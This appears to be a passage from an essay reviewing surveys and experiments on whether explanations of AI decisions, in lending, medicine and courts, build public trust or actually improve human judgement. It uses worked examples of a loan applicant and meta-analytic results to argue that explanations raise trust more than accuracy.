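One person could give most of these answers without contradicting herself. Suppose Maria thinks that people should usually get reasons for decisions about them, that a wrong diagnosis is worse than an unexplained one, and that a bank manager should decide on loans. She would rate explanations 4 out of 5 for importance. If one end of a slider were an AI that is "not at all accurate", she would move towards accuracy. In the British survey, she would choose the statement that humans should decide, and on a jury she would vote for the more accurate system for diagnosing strokes.

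The option of a human decision-maker probably explains much of the difference. It lets respondents avoid the trade-off in the survey, though not in practice, since a loan officer may be less accurate than the model. It also offers other things people may want, such as someone to argue with and someone to blame. The survey's introduction mentioned that AI systems often aim to be more accurate than humans, but the human option didn't mention accuracy, while two of the other options explicitly made the AI's decisions less accurate.

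The size of the loss in accuracy must matter too. In the British survey, "less accurate" could mean one extra mistake in a thousand decisions or a hundred. On the slider, people could give up accuracy entirely. Neither resembles the choice facing a lender whose scorecard is one percentage point less accurate than its black box. To find out what people think of that choice, researchers would have to explain that the scorecard makes slightly more mistakes at first but gives people who are wrongly refused a better chance of getting the mistake corrected, and on those terms Maria might well choose it.

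The kind of decision also matters. Whether an affected person could act on the reasons may be a more useful distinction than whether the decision concerns health care, which seems too crude. This would fit the jurors' arguments, though not obviously the visa experiment, since a rejected applicant could use an explanation to appeal or reapply. Perhaps people who were not applying for a visa thought more about how well the system would serve the public as a whole.

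### Explanations compared with other safeguards

Even if people want explanations, other measures may do more to win their trust. In the second British survey, respondents could select any number of measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. Of these respondents, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information on how AI systems made decisions about them.

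*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of trust in AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne researchers asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if organisations took each of eight measures. On average, 83% agreed at least somewhat. Agreement was highest for a right to opt out of having one's data used (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%). Monitoring the system's accuracy and letting a human override it each got 84%, and making clear who is accountable got 82%.

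None of the eight measures involved explaining how the system works or why it reached a decision, so the results can't show that people care more about safeguards than about explanations. Seven of the eight figures lie between 82% and 86%, which suggests that people will agree to almost any sensible safeguard if they don't have to choose between them. An item on explanations might have scored about the same.

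Gillespie and colleagues also estimated how strongly different attitudes predict trust in AI when a statistical model considers them together. Larger numbers mean a stronger link:

| Predictor of trust in AI | Strength |
|---|---|
| Belief that laws are adequate, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | .62 |
| Expected benefits | .23 |
| AI literacy | .11 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 |

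AI literacy here means having some training in AI, feeling able to use it and knowing where it is in use. Ana could have a degree in computer science and still not know why the lender refused her, and giving her the reasons wouldn't raise her literacy score very much. We can therefore learn little about explanations from the figure of .11, and we can't conclude from it that good institutions build trust far better than understanding does.

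There are also reasons to interpret the .62 cautiously. Someone who is confident that technology companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest already comes close to trusting AI, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The influence could also run the other way, with good experiences of AI leading people to think better of the companies behind it. Still, it is plausible that people rely heavily on institutions, because most of us can't check an AI system ourselves.

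KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, part-funded the study, although the university team carried it out independently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI, notes that online surveys like this one can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. In Nigeria, for example, participants were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

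American polls suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee trust in the businesses that use it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of people said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Yet the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it remained higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, this trust fell from 30% to 20%. Many other things changed that year, including expectations about jobs, so the poll doesn't show that learning about AI makes people trust it less.

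### Being told that AI is in use

In polls, "transparency" often means disclosure or is left undefined. Bentley University's *Americans don't trust the way businesses use AI* reports on an earlier poll in the same series as Gallup's. In that poll, 77% of Americans didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and 57% said they would be less concerned if businesses were transparent about how they used it. Respondents might have been thinking of a notice on a website or a detailed letter about their own case. They could also become less concerned and still not trust a business.

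Support for disclosure is broad. The AI Index cites a 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 79% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, reports that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care.

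About 80% of respondents wanted to know if AI helped to analyse a scan, make a diagnosis or explain lab results, compared with 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering repeat prescriptions and 56% for scheduling. More people wanted to know about uses that could affect their treatment, but more than half also wanted to know about those that probably wouldn't. A hospital that told patients about all these uses would have to send many notices, and patients might stop reading them.

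Many patients don't know whether AI has been used in their care. When Pew asked whether their health care providers had ever used it, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. Of those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used it.

Pew didn't ask whether disclosure would increase patients' trust, and they may want it for other reasons. In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether AI plays a part in their care, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Some of them may want to know about AI so that they can refuse it. Disclosure could be very valuable to them even if it didn't change their trust in AI or reduced it.

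### Trust in information nobody has seen

All of these studies measure what people say they want or would trust, which may differ from what they would do. A person who calls explanations extremely important may not read the one in her refusal letter, and someone who says he would never trust a black box may follow its advice when he is tired and has many applications to process. Nussberger and colleagues accept this limitation and would like to see what patients choose if a hospital offers them a real choice between a more accurate system and one that is easier to understand.

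Many respondents were also judging systems they knew little about. Only 24% of people in the second British survey had heard of AI tools that assess how likely someone is to repay a loan. When asked about possible drawbacks, 54% were concerned about transparency, slightly fewer than the 59% who worried that the tools would not account for individual differences. On balance, people still thought the benefits outweighed their concerns. Few of them can have been in Ana's position, and a recent refusal might change what someone wants to know.

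Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. In Ashoori and Weisz's experiment, people trusted a process more when the scenario included a promise to make information about the model's accuracy available. But participants were never told how accurate the model was, and a lender with a poor model could make the same promise. Openness reassured people, which may be reasonable because an organisation with something to hide is less likely to publish its test results, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust the model less if the published results were bad.

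A survey also can't determine what the lender owes Ana. If 90% of the public preferred a slightly more accurate black box, a government would have good reason to take the drawbacks of requiring explanations seriously. But that preference wouldn't answer Vredenburgh's argument that people need reasons in order to correct mistakes about themselves, because most of the people who benefit from the extra accuracy are not the ones whose records are wrong. A lender could also satisfy nearly everyone in these surveys with a clear, friendly letter, even if the reasons it gave didn't match what the model had done.

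## Whether explanations improve trust and judgement in experiments

In experiments, explanations have increased people's trust much more than they have improved their judgement. A clear letter could make Ana trust her lender more, and a list of reasons could make the loan officer more willing to follow the model, but neither effect would mean that the lender was making better decisions.

### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

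Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In a small study of simulated loan decisions, Sunny asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time". One of the two models in the study was wrong 35% of the time, so anyone who agreed with that statement about it would have received a high trust score for a mistaken belief.

Reliance is what people do with the advice. When the advice is a number, researchers can compare a person's estimates before and after seeing it:

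weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

If the loan officer first estimates Ana's risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40%, and settles on 35%, he has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points towards the model's estimate. His weight of advice is therefore 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on whether the model's estimate for Ana is right.

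To measure appropriate reliance, researchers therefore need cases with known answers, and they have to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose the officer reviews 100 old applications, and the model's advice is right on 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice he follows (of 80) | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong advice he follows (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Times he agrees with the model | 72 | 80 |
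| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 68 + 8 = 76 |

The explanations make him agree with the model more often but don't improve his decisions. If the researchers had tested him only on the 80 cases in which the model was right, they would have concluded that explanations improved his accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness because all the advice in the study was correct.

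### Explanations and reported trust

In 2016 René Kizilcec published an experiment with students on an online course who graded each other's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the algorithm worked, and a third group read the explanation and saw the original grades their peers had given them. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Seeing the original grades as well removed this benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, transparency made no difference to trust.

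So explanations seem to matter most to people who, like Ana, have just been disappointed. The lower trust among students who saw everything may have been justified, because a student who discovers that three classmates gave her very different grades has a reason to doubt the result.

Explanations and trust are positively but weakly correlated. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. Their abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. The results varied a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies, but they count 30 of the 90 as having measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews, which makes it harder to know what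 the average represents.

One study suggests that trust also depends on who built the tool. Residents of a district in Vienna tried a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation did little to change their views, and they trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had built it.

Sunny reports a much larger effect. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important inputs, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when people could query the model. But only 15 people took part, split among the four groups, so one unusually trusting person could have raised a group's average by half a point. Participants were also more accepting of the worse model if they could interpret or question its reasoning, which a lender should not want from its loan officers.

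### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also affect whether people challenge a decision. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

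The release presents the drop in appeals as a benefit. It would be one if people were giving up hopeless appeals, but some rulings are wrong, and appeals are how courts find out. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are mistaken, and that every appeal against a mistaken ruling succeeds:

| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against mistaken rulings | Total appeals | Mistakes left standing |
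|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 270 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 350 | 20 |

Both invented explanations reduce the number of appeals, but only one makes the court more accurate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a mistake and see whether they became more likely to appeal.

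There is some reason to suspect that the explanations reassured people rather than helping them judge the rulings. A person can learn almost nothing from a general account of how the AI works about whether the ruling in her own case is right, yet the general account produced a drop of 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the specific account. It may have given people good grounds to think that the system was usually reliable. But the researchers found that the explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected, which a court can do even when it gets the facts wrong. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect.

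*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but deters them from a justified appeal serves dignity at the expense of correcting errors. People seem to care about both. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI mainly because they expected human judges to be more accurate and thorough, and to a lesser extent because they doubted that an AI would give them a proper hearing.

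Participants only said what they would do in an imaginary case, and even with an explanation they leaned towards appealing on average, scoring above the midpoint of the scale. But a lender should be careful about treating a fall in complaints as a success. If its letter reassures Ana enough that she never asks for her file, the wrongly recorded payment will still be there when she next applies.

### A readable model and its mistakes

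*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether readable models help people to catch errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted inputs, much like Ana's scorecard. Some saw the weights and others saw a black box, and the model used either two inputs or eight. For ordinary apartments the predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

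People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box did, but they didn't follow it any more closely. For ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better, on average, to accept the model's prices unchanged.

The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information to work this out, but they corrected the price less than participants with the black box did. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

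Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a note that pointed out unusual combinations of rooms. With the note, the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared.

This is a problem for part of Rudin's case for readable models, because a loan officer could read a scorecard and still miss what is unusual about an applicant. It doesn't affect her point that experts can examine a model before anyone uses it. A developer with time to check the model would probably ask why a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment was worth $350,000.

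### Following advice whether it is right or wrong

Many earlier experiments had found that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people in these experiments. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI alone is that much more accurate than people alone, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

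Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average person did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the answer.

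On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they reached 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant improvement in the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the loan officer in the table. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

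People judging beer reviews didn't make significantly better decisions with explanations written by experts than with the AI's own, although more of them found the expert explanations useful (53% compared with 38%). When Bansal and colleagues classified a sample of participants' comments, about 9% mentioned using the explanations to read faster and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) similarly found that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations.

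The same pattern appears with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. When an answer is wrong, a fluent explanation without visible flaws may therefore be the most dangerous kind, and current models write very fluently.

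### Clinicians with a biased model

People judging beer reviews for a few dollars may have little reason to be careful. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients and saw six AI diagnoses, with or without explanations. Some of the diagnoses came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

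With a normal model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. The explanations should have revealed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

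Most of the graduate students in Ribeiro's wolf and husky experiment noticed the snow, but their task was to judge the classifier. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient and may have paid little attention to what the pictures showed about the model. A lender might benefit more from giving explanations to someone whose job is to look for faults than from printing them on every file.

Even when the model is good, explanations may add little to its advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction. The gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance.

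### What hundreds of experiments show together

Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, seem to disagree about explanations. Both express results as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = difference between two average performances ÷ typical spread of individual results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore bad advice.

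The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them automatically. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and by 26 October it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, the results were similar: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, people gained more when the AI gave explanations, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

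This is the best evidence in favour of explanations, but it is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. The benefit they report for explanations is a gain over people working alone. Persuasive advice from a strong model would produce such a gain even if people also followed its mistakes. By contrast, dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

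The kind of explanation may account for some of the change. Highlighting a word in a beer review adds little to what people can already see. A language model's explanation of a calculation or a piece of code may set out steps that people can check and learn from. If that is the reason, the result applies less to credit decisions, where explanations usually have no steps that lead to a verifiable answer.

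### When explanations help

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people ignore explanations when checking the AI seems to take more effort than it is worth. They tested this with 731 people who tried to find the way out of mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard, a clear explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, and people followed fewer wrong answers. They followed more wrong answers when the explanation was hard to understand, and fewer when a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

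A loan officer can't yet know whether Ana will default, but he can check the facts behind the prediction that she will. If the screen shows "missed payments: −20 points" beside the two dated entries from her bank, he can see within seconds that both have the same date. Without those entries, he would have to find the bank records himself, which he probably wouldn't do on a busy afternoon.

People also do better when they have to think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers with these designs, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. A lender that chose software by asking staff which version they preferred might therefore choose one that leads them to accept more wrong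 answers.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment. Participants priced all twelve apartments on their own before seeing the model's predictions, and could then revise their prices. Those who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the fourth experiment supports it.

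Deciding first takes time, and a lender with thousands of applications may not want to pay for that time. The lender could use the method only for applicants close to the pass mark and for files with unusual combinations of facts.

### From online tasks to a loan office

Most of these experiments recruited people online, who spent about 15 minutes on decisions that affected nobody, whereas a loan officer has more training and more to lose. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that use them may underestimate its benefits. If larger bonuses made people in the maze experiments more careful, the prospect of losing a real loan might also make loan officers more careful.

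Experience does not guarantee good judgement, however. The clinicians in Jabbour's study and the recruiters who did worse with the more accurate AI were all professionals. Both experiments also used hypothetical cases, so they do not show how people behave with real patients or applicants.

Very little of this evidence covers long periods. A loan officer who uses the same model for two years might learn from its explanations where it tends to go wrong, or he might stop reading them by the second week. A lender could test this by occasionally adding an old file with a known error, such as a payment recorded twice, to his work and checking whether he catches it.
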